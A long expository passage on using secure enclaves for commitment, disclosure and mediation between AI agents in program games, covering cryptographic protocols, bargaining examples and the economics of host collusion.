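Column can also show a signed verdict to others. Pass and colleagues describe a way to make such evidence deniable. The sender proves that it has either valid evidence or the recipient's secret identity key. An honest recipient accepts the proof because it knows that nobody else has its key. An outsider can't tell whether the sender had valid evidence, because the recipient could have used its own key to produce the same proof.

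### Enforcing a limit on questions

If Row hosts the checker, it can simply stop answering. But Column may want to ask questions while Row is offline, using an enclave on its own machine or in the cloud. The enclave then has to keep count:

```
on question(x):
    if used == limit:
        refuse
    used = used + 1
    return verdict(p, x)
```

Pass and colleagues formalise this as stateful obfuscation. An owner gives a server a protected program with its own memory. The server must learn no more than it would by querying a remote machine that ran the program and kept its memory private. In their example, a hospital places a sensitive database on a cloud server and lets analysts ask statistical questions until they have used up a privacy budget, after which the program returns only an error.

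There is a proof that enclaves can provide stateful obfuscation, and that even ideal software obfuscation and secure hardware without memory cannot. Without stored state, a host could restart the program as often as it liked, so a limit of one question could not be enforced.

In their model, an enclave keeps its state between calls and the host can't return it to an earlier one. Real hosts may be able to, but Row can guard against this by encrypting p with a key that exists only in the memory of one running enclave. A restart then destroys p as well as the count, and a second copy of the enclave can't read p. Row has to send p again after every power cut, but if the enclave saved p and the count to disk instead, the host could restore an old file. The limit should also cover all questions about p, whoever asks them, because Column could get around a limit per customer by using different names.

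### Disclosing a secret on conditions

A verdict isn't enough when the terms of a deal depend on the secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program games to such cases. Each player has private information, called a type, and everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. After learning their types, the players submit devices that read one another. Each device determines its owner's move and which other players learn its owner's type, which it can withhold but not misreport.

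The main example is a war over territory. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 10 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. Column has a 20% chance of being strong, in which case it wins 80% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and wins 30% of the time. Fighting then has an expected payoff of 7 for a strong Column and 2 for a weak one.

Row makes a single offer without knowing Column's strength. Column would always accept 7, which would leave Row with 3. An offer of 2 leaves Row with 8 if Column is weak, but leads to war if Column is strong, and Row then gets 1. Offering 2 gives Row an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, so Row offers 2, and one time in five there is a war that both sides would have given something up to avoid.

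A strong Column could prevent the war by letting Row's inspectors in. But they would also discover a weak point, and a sneak attack there would gain Row 1 and cost Column 3. Column would get an offer of 7 and then lose 3, so it prefers to fight. (Without inspection, Row would have to guess between two locations, and a wrong guess costs it 2, so it doesn't attack.)

Conditional disclosure solves this. Column's device reveals its type only if Row's device is programmed to offer 8 to a strong Column and 2 to a weak one, and never to attack. A strong Column gets 8 instead of 7, a weak one still gets 2, and Row averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8.

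The general theorem covers any plan μ that specifies the players' moves for each combination of types, including moves chosen by a shared lottery. The plan can be an equilibrium if each player j of each type tⱼ expects a payoff xⱼ that satisfies

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ maxₐ E[uⱼ(t, a, τ₋ⱼ)].

The right-hand side is the most that player j can expect from any move a while the others follow the punishment plan τ₋ⱼ. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that every equilibrium meets this condition. Players can therefore reach any efficient outcome (one where nobody could gain without someone else losing) that gives each of them at least this minimum.

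An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, for devices that could not disclose types, also required that no player gain by pretending to be another type. The deal above would not meet this requirement because a weak Column would claim to be strong and collect 8. Verified disclosure makes the requirement unnecessary.

The theorem requires the devices to share a source of random numbers and to hide their types from anyone who deviates, since the punishment may work only if the deviator doesn't know them. Like clique programs, the devices must also cooperate only with the exact devices in the agreed set. DiGiovanni and Clifton relax this last condition by extending Oesterheld's simulation program. A deviator can then gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where ε is again the small probability of unconditional cooperation and u is the largest payoff in the game. With u = 5, this limit is about 0.54 when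 ε is 0.05 and 0.10 when ε is 0.01.

An enclave can verify a type that is part of a program, such as a maximum price. It can also check facts that someone else has signed. Russinovich and colleagues describe a boat owner who wants to know that a customer is over 30, licensed, insured and able to pay. A checker could confirm this from digital documents without showing them to the owner. But an enclave can't directly measure things in the physical world, such as the size of an army.

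An agent that lets another read its device may reveal its type, or private information, because the source code may contain it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of both agents could meet in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other agent's device has withheld. An enclave could serve as the box if it allowed only a few fixed outputs.

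In the war example, a verdict-only checker might be enough, since it could certify that Column is strong without revealing the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss when such partial disclosure is enough and give examples where it isn't.

### An inspector that forgets

A player can use a device to commit not to misuse a secret in the current game, but may remember the secret in the next one. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study what changes if players can credibly commit to forgetting. They model this as a pill that a player takes in view of the others. For the rest of the game, the player can't distinguish certain situations that it could distinguish before. The pill doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff.

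Their first application is to a paradox described by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which a buyer can't judge information without seeing it but has no reason to pay after seeing it. Suppose a report is equally likely to be worth $100 to Column or nothing, and Row could sell a good one elsewhere for $60. Column would pay at most $50 without looking, so Row would offer it only worthless reports. If Column could read a report first, it would keep both the knowledge and the money. But if Column's inspector forgets every report it doesn't buy, they can trade a good report for $80, and each gain $20. NDAI agreements, in which AI agents bargain over inventions inside enclaves, use the same principle.

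In the war example, an inspector could assess Column's strength, settle the division of territory and forget the weak point. Schlegel and Sun suggest something similar, in which generals visit each other's bases, negotiate and then forget what they saw.

Forgetting can help even a player who has nothing to hide. In another of their examples, a pharmacy deals with the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A pharmacy that remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second, it charges 0.6 if the customer bought on the first day and 0.3 if not. Customers who would pay at least 0.6 buy on both days, and those who would pay between 0.3 and 0.6 wait until the second, so the pharmacy earns an average of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. If it forgets the customer overnight, it charges 0.5 each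 day and earns an average of 0.5, because the customer no longer has a reason to wait.

Forgetting can also give an agent an advantage in bargaining. Suppose a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 for a carpet offers $4,000, and the seller, who values it at $2,000, asks for $10,000. Ordinarily, each side holds out for a while to seem stubborn. But a buyer who keeps forgetting how long the negotiation has lasted never has a new reason to concede. In Schlegel and Sun's equilibrium, the seller sees this and accepts $4,000. They avoid the delay, but the buyer gets most of the benefit. This result assumes that only the buyer can forget.

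People can't take such a pill, but an owner can send a program to inspect on their behalf. The secret should enter the enclave encrypted, and the measured code should release only a decision and save nothing. Schnabl and colleagues use a fresh virtual machine for each session, with blank memory and no permanent storage. The inspector could even be a language model. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors ran within 7% of their usual speed with confidential computing switched on.

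Column can keep its inspector private if a public wrapper limits the inspector to a single use and a one-bit answer. Row then knows that at most one bit can leak, but not which bit Column chose to learn.

Evidence from the enclave shows that its code is designed to erase the secret, but the host could pause the machine before that happens. The secret would then remain in encrypted memory, and Row would have to rely on the hardware to protect it for as long as the host kept the machine powered. Someone who extracts a trade secret from a paused enclave a year later can still use it, whereas forged evidence is useful to a cheat only until the game ends.

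## Should the agents share one enclave or run one each?

Two agents with separate enclaves have to check each other's evidence and maintain a secure channel between two machines. They could instead send their programs to a single enclave, which would show each program the other's text, run both and make the moves. This is close to the single computer in Tennenholtz's setup, except that somebody has to host the enclave.

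### A mediator that players may decline

Game theorists call a go-between of this kind a mediator. Monderer and Tennenholtz proposed the version that best fits an enclave. Tennenholtz describes it in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* as a reliable party that plays for anyone who asks, following a rule it announces in advance. The mediator can't force anyone to use it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. With the payoffs used here, the game becomes:

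| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it yields 3 instead of 1 if the counterpart delegates too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player whose counterpart defects gets 1 whether it delegates or defects.

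The outcome depends heavily on what the mediator does when only one player delegates to it. If it cooperated on that player's behalf, the other player could decline to delegate, defect and get a payoff of 5. In a trade, the mediator could also cancel the deal. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), the voting prompt for language-model traders includes a warning that cancelling prevents exploitation but may discourage use of the mediator.

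*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) formally defines a mediator. Each player i may send the mediator a message from a finite set Mᵢ, or send nothing. If C is the group of players who sent a message, the mediator uses a function c_C to turn their messages into a probability distribution over the group's joint moves. A mediator is minimal if the only possible message is "play for me". Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a minimal mediator can produce any equilibrium in which everyone delegates.

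Because the distribution covers joint moves, the mediator can hold a lottery. In the earlier market-entry game, for example, it can toss a coin to decide which firm enters. If one firm declines, the mediator enters on the other's behalf, and the firm that declined earns at most 1 instead of an average of 5.

Mediators can also deter groups of players from deviating together, which was their original purpose. Tennenholtz reports that a symmetric game with n players has an efficient equilibrium that no group of up to k players would want to leave, if k! divides n. For example, a game with 120 players meets this condition for k = 5, because 5! = 120.

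In a program game, unlike a mediated game, every move comes from a program that the other players can read, so FairBot can recognise when an unfamiliar program will cooperate. A mediator only has information about who delegated and what they told it. If Column doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for Row even if Column was about to cooperate. The clique program also defects against any different program, even one that would cooperate, so submitting it has the same payoffs as delegating.

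*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) studies a stronger mediator, which also sees the moves of players who decline to use it. An enclave could see those moves only if the players sent them to it or moved first.

Players can decline to use the mediator, so its rule has to be worth accepting. Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators by reinforcement learning and found that agents may refuse to delegate to a mediator that only maximises the group's total payoff. The researchers fixed this by adding constraints that reward agents for delegating.

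Language models seem to understand the offer of a mediator. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models proposed mediators, voted on them, and then chose whether to delegate. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation, their average payoff was 0.07 without a mechanism and 0.70 with a mediator. It reached 1.00 after a simulated process in which models with higher payoffs became more common. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, averaged only 0.24 with a mediator.

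The mediator in those games was part of the experiment's software, so its honesty was not a concern. A human mediator might exploit what the players disclose, and Schlegel and Sun cite work showing that many standard auction designs fail when the auctioneer can do this. An attested mediator lets the players check the rule beforehand, and key custody prevents a player who has delegated from also moving independently.

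### Install and resume

Pass and colleagues provide a formal model for comparing the two designs. They represent all the world's enclave-capable processors as one ideal service, called G_att, with a registry of the machines that may use it. Its two main operations are:

```
install(session, program):
    id = new random number
    store (session, program, empty memory) under id
    return id

resume(id, input):
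    output, memory = program(input, memory)
    signature = sign(maker_key, session, id, program, output)
    return output, signature
```

The owner of a registered machine installs a program once and can resume it many times. Anyone can get the public key from G_att and check a signature. A valid signature shows that some genuine processor produced this output from this program.

The model leaves out side channels and physical attacks, and it gives every processor the same signing key. The shared key represents SGX's original group signatures, which show that a genuine chip signed a statement but not which chip. Most of the problems arise because every application also uses this key, so evidence from one protocol can also count as evidence in others.

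### The protocol with two enclaves

In two-party computation, Row and Column want to compute a function f of their private inputs and learn nothing but the result. In a program game, the inputs could be their programs and the result their moves. Pass and colleagues' protocol works as follows when both have enclaves:

1. Each owner installs the same public program, set to play either Row's or Column's part. Each enclave picks a secret number and returns a signed public value derived from it.
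2. The owners exchange these values. Each checks that the signature covers the agreed program and the current session.
3. Each owner gives their enclave the counterpart's value and their own private input. The enclave derives a shared key, as in the Diffie–Hellman exchange in TLS, and encrypts the input with it. The owners exchange the encrypted inputs.
4. Each enclave decrypts the counterpart's input, computes f and gives the result to its owner.

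The cryptography takes a small, fixed number of steps no matter how long f takes to compute, because f runs as ordinary code inside the enclaves.

Pass and colleagues prove that this protocol is universally composable, meaning that it stays secure whatever other protocols run at the same time. The proof uses a simulator, a hypothetical program without access to the honest party's input that produces messages an attacker can't distinguish from real ones. The real messages therefore reveal nothing beyond the result.

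The simulator has to start with a dummy input for the honest party. When it later learns the correct result, it needs a genuine signature on it, which it can't forge. Pass and colleagues therefore add a backdoor to the program. In step 4, an owner can supply a value v, which the enclave signs instead of the result. Honest owners leave v empty, and a dishonest owner who uses it corrupts only the answer they receive.

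The backdoor is harmless when the goal is to learn something, but not when the enclave's output is a move. If the same code held Row's payment key, Row could set v to "defect" and the enclave would sign it. So an agent has to keep the backdoor out of the code that makes moves, and would need a new proof for the modified program.

The proof also relies on anonymous signatures. Some processors sign with a key that identifies the machine. Pass and colleagues note that the protocol would lose its guarantee on those processors, because Column could show outsiders that Row had taken part.

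### When one side has no enclave

A shared enclave is attractive partly because the agents don't need their own hardware. But Pass and colleagues prove that if even one party lacks a secure processor, universally composable computation is impossible without further setup. They called this counter-intuitive in their conference talk, since an enclave looks like a trusted third party that can compute anything.

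One reason for each agent to run its own enclave is that an agent can show the evidence it receives to third parties. Suppose Row has an enclave and Column has only a laptop. When Row sends evidence, Column can show it to a competitor as proof that someone with an enclave took part in the deal, because Column couldn't have produced the signature on a laptop. If Column had an enclave too, the evidence wouldn't show the competitor that anyone else took part, because Column could have produced it alone.

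The formal argument uses a commitment, which fixes a value but keeps it hidden until the sender reveals it. Column, which has no enclave, commits to a value and sends the commitment to Row, which has one. To prove security against a dishonest Column, the simulator has to recover the value from Column's messages. The simulator has no access to an enclave in this case and Row does, so Row can recover anything the simulator can. Row could then learn every committed value before Column reveals it. With two enclaves, the protocol can require Column to enter the value into its own enclave, where the simulator can read it.

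The theorem rules out a very strong guarantee, but it doesn't imply that a shared enclave leaks its users' inputs. Two agents making a single purchase may not need that guarantee. Agents that run many deals at once have more reason to want it, because evidence from one deal could affect another.

Pass and colleagues restore the guarantee with a "global augmented common reference string", a public value whose issuer can also give each party a secret identity key. Honest parties never request their keys. The keys exist for the simulator, which needs the right one to open each backdoor in the enclave's program. The server also uses the deniable proof described earlier to hide its evidence.

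The resulting protocol works for any number of clients and one server:

1. The enclave creates a public key for each client.
2. Each client sends an encrypted input, along with a new key for the reply.
3. The enclave returns a list of all the encrypted inputs it received.
4. Each client checks that its own input is on the list, and the clients confirm with one another that they are all dealing with the same enclave id.
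5. Each client sends an encrypted "ok". Once the enclave has them all, it computes the result and returns it encrypted.

Step 4 prevents the host from running several copies of the enclave and giving each client a different one.

The extra setup requires considerable trust in another party, which Pass and colleagues suggest could be the chip maker. One of the backdoors reveals the enclave's decryption key for a client to anyone who presents that client's identity key. If the issuer and the host worked together, they could read every input.

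### Selling an invention inside one enclave

In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) analyze the economics of a shared enclave for a seller with an invention and a buyer who might invest in it. The seller faces Arrow's paradox, because the buyer can use the invention for free after seeing it.

Let ω be the invention's value with the buyer's investment. Without it, the seller can still earn α₀ω, where α₀ is between 0 and 1. If the seller discloses a part worth ω̂, the payoffs are:

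| | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays P | P + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − P |
| Buyer takes the idea | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

The buyer always saves P by taking the idea, so the seller discloses nothing. The seller then gets α₀ω and the buyer gets 0. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

In an NDAI agreement, the seller and the buyer each send an AI agent into one enclave. The seller's agent reveals the invention there, and the two agents negotiate. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, the enclave deletes everything. The enclave is a mediator in Monderer and Tennenholtz's sense because both sides can decline to use it, though they then face the hold-up problem again.

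Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally. The seller's share of the total value is then

θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

For example, suppose an invention is worth $1 million with investment and $400,000 without it. Then α₀ = 0.4 and θ = 0.7, so the buyer pays $700,000. Each side is $300,000 better off than with no deal. If the enclave is secure and the agents make no mistakes, full disclosure at the price θω is the only equilibrium.

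A buyer can undermine the equal split by making a commitment of its own. If the buyer gives its agent a budget of only $500,000, the seller may accept that amount, since it is still more than $400,000. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the seller could disclose less, or that both sides could inspect the budget first. Inspecting the budget first is easy to build into an attested program.

A buyer's agent that sees the whole invention can notice problems that a checker confirming only particular properties would miss. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds. The product is an elephant, and the buyer never thought to ask how much water it drinks.

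**Imperfect security.** If enclaves can fail, the seller can split the secret among several providers so that any k of them could reconstruct it. Let p_k be the chance that k colluding providers get caught, and C the penalty for each. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

ω ≤ k · C · p_k/(1 − p_k).

Stephenson and colleagues consider five providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They assume a 4.4% chance of detection and a penalty of $7.5 billion, based on the future profits of the confidential computing market. The limit on the invention's value is then about $1 billion. For a more valuable invention, they suggest disclosing only a part worth that much, which assumes that part of an invention is worth something to the buyer.

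The agents also have to read the invention to negotiate over it. If one enclave reassembles the secret for them, its host could steal it without accomplices. With k = 1 and the paper's 0.5% chance of detecting a single breach, the limit falls to about $38 million. The agents could instead compute on the separate pieces without joining them, but this would be very slow for a language model.

The buyer's agent might offer too little, in which case the seller's agent refuses and the deal fails, or too much, in which case a budget cap limits the buyer's loss. Stephenson and colleagues model the error as equally likely to be anywhere between −E and E, on a scale where the best possible invention is worth 1. With θ = 0.6, the buyer gains on average if E is below 0.4 without a budget cap, or below 0.6 with one.

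They describe the scheme as surprisingly robust, but its robustness depends on the seller's alternatives. When errors range up to twice θ, the buyer's average payoff is (6 − 11θ)/24, which is positive only if θ is below 6/11. Since θ can't be less than 1/2, this requires α₀ to be below 1/11. In the example above, where θ = 0.7, the buyer would lose money on average with an agent this error-prone.

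A seller's agent that discloses too little does less harm in the model, because it only shrinks the deal, but this may be the more common mistake in practice. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to answer a buyer's question about an invention, and a judge model scored how much they revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told there was no enclave and 0.45 when they were told there was one. A passing attestation check raised it only to 0.47, while a failing one cut it to 0.09.

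All ten models became more guarded when the check failed, but when it passed, seven became more open and three became less open. Both the enclave and the check were fictional, and a model can reasonably distrust such a claim. Still, Bottazzi and Park also tried NDAI-style negotiation in the board game *Diplomacy*. They expected more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

### How the designs compare

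| | One shared enclave | One enclave each |
|---|---|---|
| Host | One of the owners, or a third party | Each owner, or a cloud company of their choice |
| Who can stop the run | The one host | Either host |
| Chip maker | Both owners trust the same one | Each owner also trusts the other's |
| Secret strategies | Together on one machine | At home if the agents exchange only evidence and moves |
| Bargaining messages | Stay inside the machine | Cross the network |
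| Connections for n agents | n | n(n − 1)/2 |

Whether separate enclaves protect secrets better than a shared one depends on what the agents compute. Two clique programs exchange only evidence and moves, so each strategy stays on its owner's machine. In Pass and colleagues' protocol, however, each enclave decrypts the other side's input. Row's secret then sits on a machine that Column controls, and Column has the most to gain from breaking into it. A shared enclave on a neutral host avoids this.

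For the same reason, using two chip makers doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. If Row uses Intel and Column uses AMD, a flaw in either chip can expose both inputs to a joint computation or let one side fake its program. Mixing makers helps when an attacker has to break several enclaves to succeed, as in the scheme that splits a secret among providers.

In both designs, a host can stop the run, which is a problem. A shared enclave gives this power to one party, which is worrying if that party is also a player. With separate enclaves, either host can stop the run after seeing the result but before the counterpart gets it, although trusted clocks in both enclaves can limit the advantage.

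A shared enclave is faster when the agents exchange many messages. If a round trip between continents takes a tenth of a second, 20 offers, each with a reply, take two seconds, while the delay inside one machine is negligible. For a single computation, the two-enclave protocol is faster because it needs only two exchanges of messages, one for keys and one for inputs. The provably secure version of the shared enclave needs several more to confirm that everyone is using the same enclave.

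Sharing one enclave is much simpler when there are many agents. One hundred agents need 100 connections if they share an enclave, but 4,950 if each runs its own and connects to all the others. With separate enclaves, each one also has to repeat the whole of any joint calculation. Rival Ethereum traders already share enclaves. The shared machine must be large enough to run every agent, which is easy for small programs but expensive for language models.

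### When would a host cheat?

In *TEE^BFT*, Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025) pessimistically assume that anyone with physical access to an enclave can extract its secrets. Under that assumption, the host's fear of getting caught is what protects users. The three work at Subzero Labs, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

For a single host, let ω be the prize, q the chance of detection and F the penalty. Cheating pays if (1 − q)ω > qF, or

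ω/F > q/(1 − q).

With q = 5.3%, the value Shamis and colleagues use, cheating pays once the prize exceeds about 5.6% of the penalty. A cloud company with $135 billion to lose would resist any prize below $7.5 billion. A small operator who would lose $20,000 of business would be tempted by any prize worth more than about $1,100 after subtracting the cost of the attack.

If K hosts have to collude, they share the prize and are more likely to get caught. The chance of detection becomes p_K = 1 − (1 − q)^K, and collusion pays if

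(1 − p_K) · ω/K > p_K · F.

Shamis and colleagues also distinguish the total value in a system, V, from the share β that thieves can take before someone notices. Someone who secretly reads a stock exchange's orders, for example, can profit from the trades during that time but can't take the whole market. The most that the system can safely hold is

V = K · F · p_K / (β(1 − p_K)).

With five hosts, K = 3, p_K = 15%, β = 6% and F = $135 billion, this comes to $1.19 trillion.

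This is more than a thousand times the limit in the NDAI paper, which Stephenson also co-wrote and in which theft also requires three of five providers to collude. The larger penalty accounts for a factor of 18, the higher chance of detection for about 4, and the cap on what thieves can take for about 17. The cap doesn't apply to an invention, which a thief can copy all at once, so the limit for an invention is about $71 billion.

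The other two factors are also generous. The 15% chance of detection comes from estimates of how often price-fixing cartels get caught in a year, and a quiet attack on a chip could be easier or harder to detect. The $135 billion is 7.5% of the market value of a $1.8 trillion company, and the calculation assumes that all the hosts are that large. Colluders would choose the hosts with the least to lose. If the second-largest host has half as much at stake as the largest, the third a third, and so on, the limit falls from $1.19 trillion to about $400 billion.

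These penalties also fall on companies. An employee with access to the machines has far less to lose than the company and doesn't have to share any gains with shareholders.

Colluding hosts face a coordination problem. Refusing to collude is always an equilibrium, because a host who tries to collude alone gets nothing and risks exposure. But Shamis and colleagues show that if each host has a slightly different private estimate of the payoff, they will collude almost whenever it is profitable. The hosts could also use attested clique programs to guarantee one another's cooperation.

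An owner who hosts the enclave at home needs no accomplices to cheat, and may have little to lose beyond the current deal. That may be acceptable for small payments between clique programs that share no secrets. For a trade secret, the owners should look for a neutral host with much more at stake. If the chance of detection is 5.3%, the host should stand to lose about 18 times what the secret is worth.

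## Who verifies, commits and learns the result first?

The single computer in Tennenholtz's game accepts both programs at the same moment and makes both moves together, but enclaves on a network have to take turns sending messages. One agent therefore shows its measurement before it has seen the other's, one commits to its program while the other is still free to choose, and one receives the result before the other. Going first can help or hurt an agent, depending on the game.

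### Showing a program first

In the early-attestation handshake, Column's enclave, as the server, sends its evidence before Row has proved anything. Row's owner could exploit this by connecting a throwaway program that reads Column's measurement, reports it to the owner and disconnects. If Column runs a published program, Row's owner can identify it from the measurement and choose the best reply to it.

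In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this trick gains nothing against the clique program, because Row's best reply is still to submit a copy of it.

The game of Chicken is less forgiving. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare:

| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The best reply to a driver who dares is to swerve, and the best reply to one who swerves is to dare. The clique program for this game swerves if its counterpart is identical and dares otherwise. What Row gains by looking first depends on what it finds:

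| Column's program | Row's best reply | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | Dare | 4 | 1 |
| Swerve only for an identical program | Submit the same program | 3 | 3 |
| Always dare | Swerve | 1 | 4 |

Column can safely show its program first if Row's best reply to it is the one Column wants. This is true of the clique program and, unfortunately, of "always dare", but not of "always swerve".

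### Committing first

Suppose Row puts the only key to its move in an enclave programmed to always dare, and sends Column the attestation while Column is still free to choose. Column can then check that Row is unable to swerve. Column gets 1 by swerving and 0 by daring, so it swerves and Row gets 4. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay on an internet forum, compares this kind of commitment to a driver throwing out the steering wheel.

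In the essay, "first" refers to what each agent has learned by the time it commits, so committing earlier by the clock isn't enough. If Row commits to daring on Monday and Column does the same on Tuesday without having heard from Row, both get 0.

Each agent therefore wants to commit before it hears from the other, when it knows little about the other and hasn't thought carefully. In the essay's worst case, two AI systems have each promised to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

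Suppose Row and Column can share $10 million, but a legal cap limits Column to $6 million. The Nash solution gives each of them $5 million. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side 62.5% of its maximum, which is $6.25 million for Row and $3.75 million for Column. If Row's program insists on $6.25 million and Column's on $5 million, there is no deal, even though both owners thought they were being reasonable. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies failures of this kind, in which the players don't coordinate on one equilibrium. Most earlier work on program games looked only at the equilibria.

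The essay makes these claims tentatively and gives no formal model. An obvious objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. The essay replies that people also find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system may only have to change its code. Enclaves strengthen this reply because they would let an agent prove the change to a stranger.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found some evidence of a milder first-mover advantage when agents negotiated contracts in a board game. When the contracts divided points, the agent that opened the negotiation got about 60% of them, even on boards that gave neither side an advantage. When the contracts divided tiles instead, the split was close to even. Opening a negotiation is much weaker than making an irrevocable commitment, so this is limited evidence of how agents with enclaves would fare.

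### Conditional commitments

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row commits unconditionally to cooperating, Column defects. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no such one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation, and that conditional commitments can require agents to reveal their strategies or source code.

But a conditional commitment also lets the first mover demand more than an equal share. Suppose Row attests this program before Column has chosen one:

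```
if counterpart_program == always_cooperate:
    defect with probability 0.6, otherwise cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Column gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average by submitting "always cooperate" and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Column therefore submits "always cooperate", and Row averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Row could raise the probability of defection to almost 2/3, bringing its own average close to 4.33 and leaving Column with barely more than 1. The clique program is safe to show first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an owner who can commit first has a reason to choose a program that earns more at the other owner's expense.

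Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments. They call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players make such commitments one after another, in any order, leaves its equilibria unchanged. They compare two published escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete, and find that only one is resilient. In the other, the seller can commit to a strategy that forces the buyer to dispute delivery of an item that arrived, and the buyer then loses a deposit.

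Checking a game for this weakness is easy when it has two players who can see every earlier move, but intractable in general. Carrying out the attack can be much simpler. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that the attacker's program only needs to check whether the victim has submitted exactly the program the attacker demanded, without analyzing the victim's code. An enclave can do this by comparing measurements.

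### Sealing both programs before opening either

Two agents can avoid a race by committing to their programs before either sees the other's. Each agent sends a seal:

```
seal = hash(measurement, public key for the move, random number)
```

The random number prevents guessing, as it does in the hash of a private program. Each agent opens its seal only after both seals have arrived, so neither could have chosen its program in response to the other's. To open a seal, the agent sends the three values, along with evidence that an enclave with that measurement holds the private key.

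This fails if an agent can refuse to open its commitment. If Column opens first and Row doesn't like what it sees, Row can claim that its machine crashed and start again with a different program. Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, in *Fairness in an Unfair World* (2017), give the example of a bidder who learns that she has lost an auction, blames the network and returns with a bid just above the winning one. A winning bidder could use the same trick to pay less. If Column's sealed bid was $60 and Row's was $80, Row could restart with $61 and save $19.

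In Chicken, the same freedom to restart hurts Row, because it lets Column commit first. If Column knows that Row will restart whenever both have sealed "dare", Column can seal "dare" every time. Row then sees Column's move, restarts and swerves, and Column gets 4.

The agents can prevent restarts by naming the account for each move before they exchange seals. Only the sealed program then has the key to that account, so a replacement can't make the move. Row can still refuse to play, unless the agents have put down deposits or agreed on a default move for anyone who doesn't open their seal. The agents could also have the two enclaves open both seals together, but that requires a fair way of releasing information to both owners.

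Committing simultaneously isn't always better for the players than committing in turn. If the only programs in Chicken were "swerve" and "dare", the symmetric equilibrium would have each player choose "dare" half the time. They would average 2 each and crash in one game out of four. Committing in turn gives the first player 4 and the second 1, for a total of 5 instead of 4.

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) finds a similar problem in games where one player (the sender) has information, the other (the receiver) acts on it, and both can commit to payments. If they commit simultaneously, there can be equilibria with lower total welfare than any in the original game. If the receiver commits first and there are finitely many actions, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but bad ones can exist too. So the agents would have to decide whether they care more about avoiding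 the worst outcome or about being able to reach the best one.

### Why stopping early pays

After the agents commit, they still have to exchange something, such as signed payments. In the earlier example, Row's host waited for Column's payment and then cut the power, so Row got 5 and Column got 0. Cryptographers call a protocol fair if both parties get the result or neither does.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two parties can't even toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. Suppose they use r rounds and, when both are honest, end with the same bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then one of them can shift the probability of the other's result by at least

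ε / (4r + 1).

To cheat, a party only has to follow the protocol and stop at the right time. At every point, each party has a default bit that it will use if the other goes silent. The two defaults are independent before any messages are sent and usually agree by the end, so at some point one party's current default must give information about what the other's will be after the next message. A party that wants heads can look at its own default, then send the next message or stop, whichever is more likely to leave the other with heads.

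Cleve lists 4r + 1 simple strategies of this kind and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one strategy achieves that bias. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2. Ten rounds then allow a bias of at least 1.2 percentage points, and 100 rounds allow at least 0.12 percentage points. To get the bias below one in a million, the parties would need about 125,000 rounds.

Cleve also describes a protocol that limits the damage by tossing many coins and taking the majority. A party that stops early can spoil only one toss, which can change the majority only if the rest are tied. With 101 tosses, the other 100 are tied about 8% of the time. This may be good enough for a small lottery, such as deciding which of two firms enters a market, but not for exchanging one valuable secret.

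Enclaves alone don't remove the problem. An enclave without a clock has to rely on its host to report that the counterpart has gone silent. The host can withhold the enclave's next message, falsely report silence, and read the default result before deciding whether to deliver the message.

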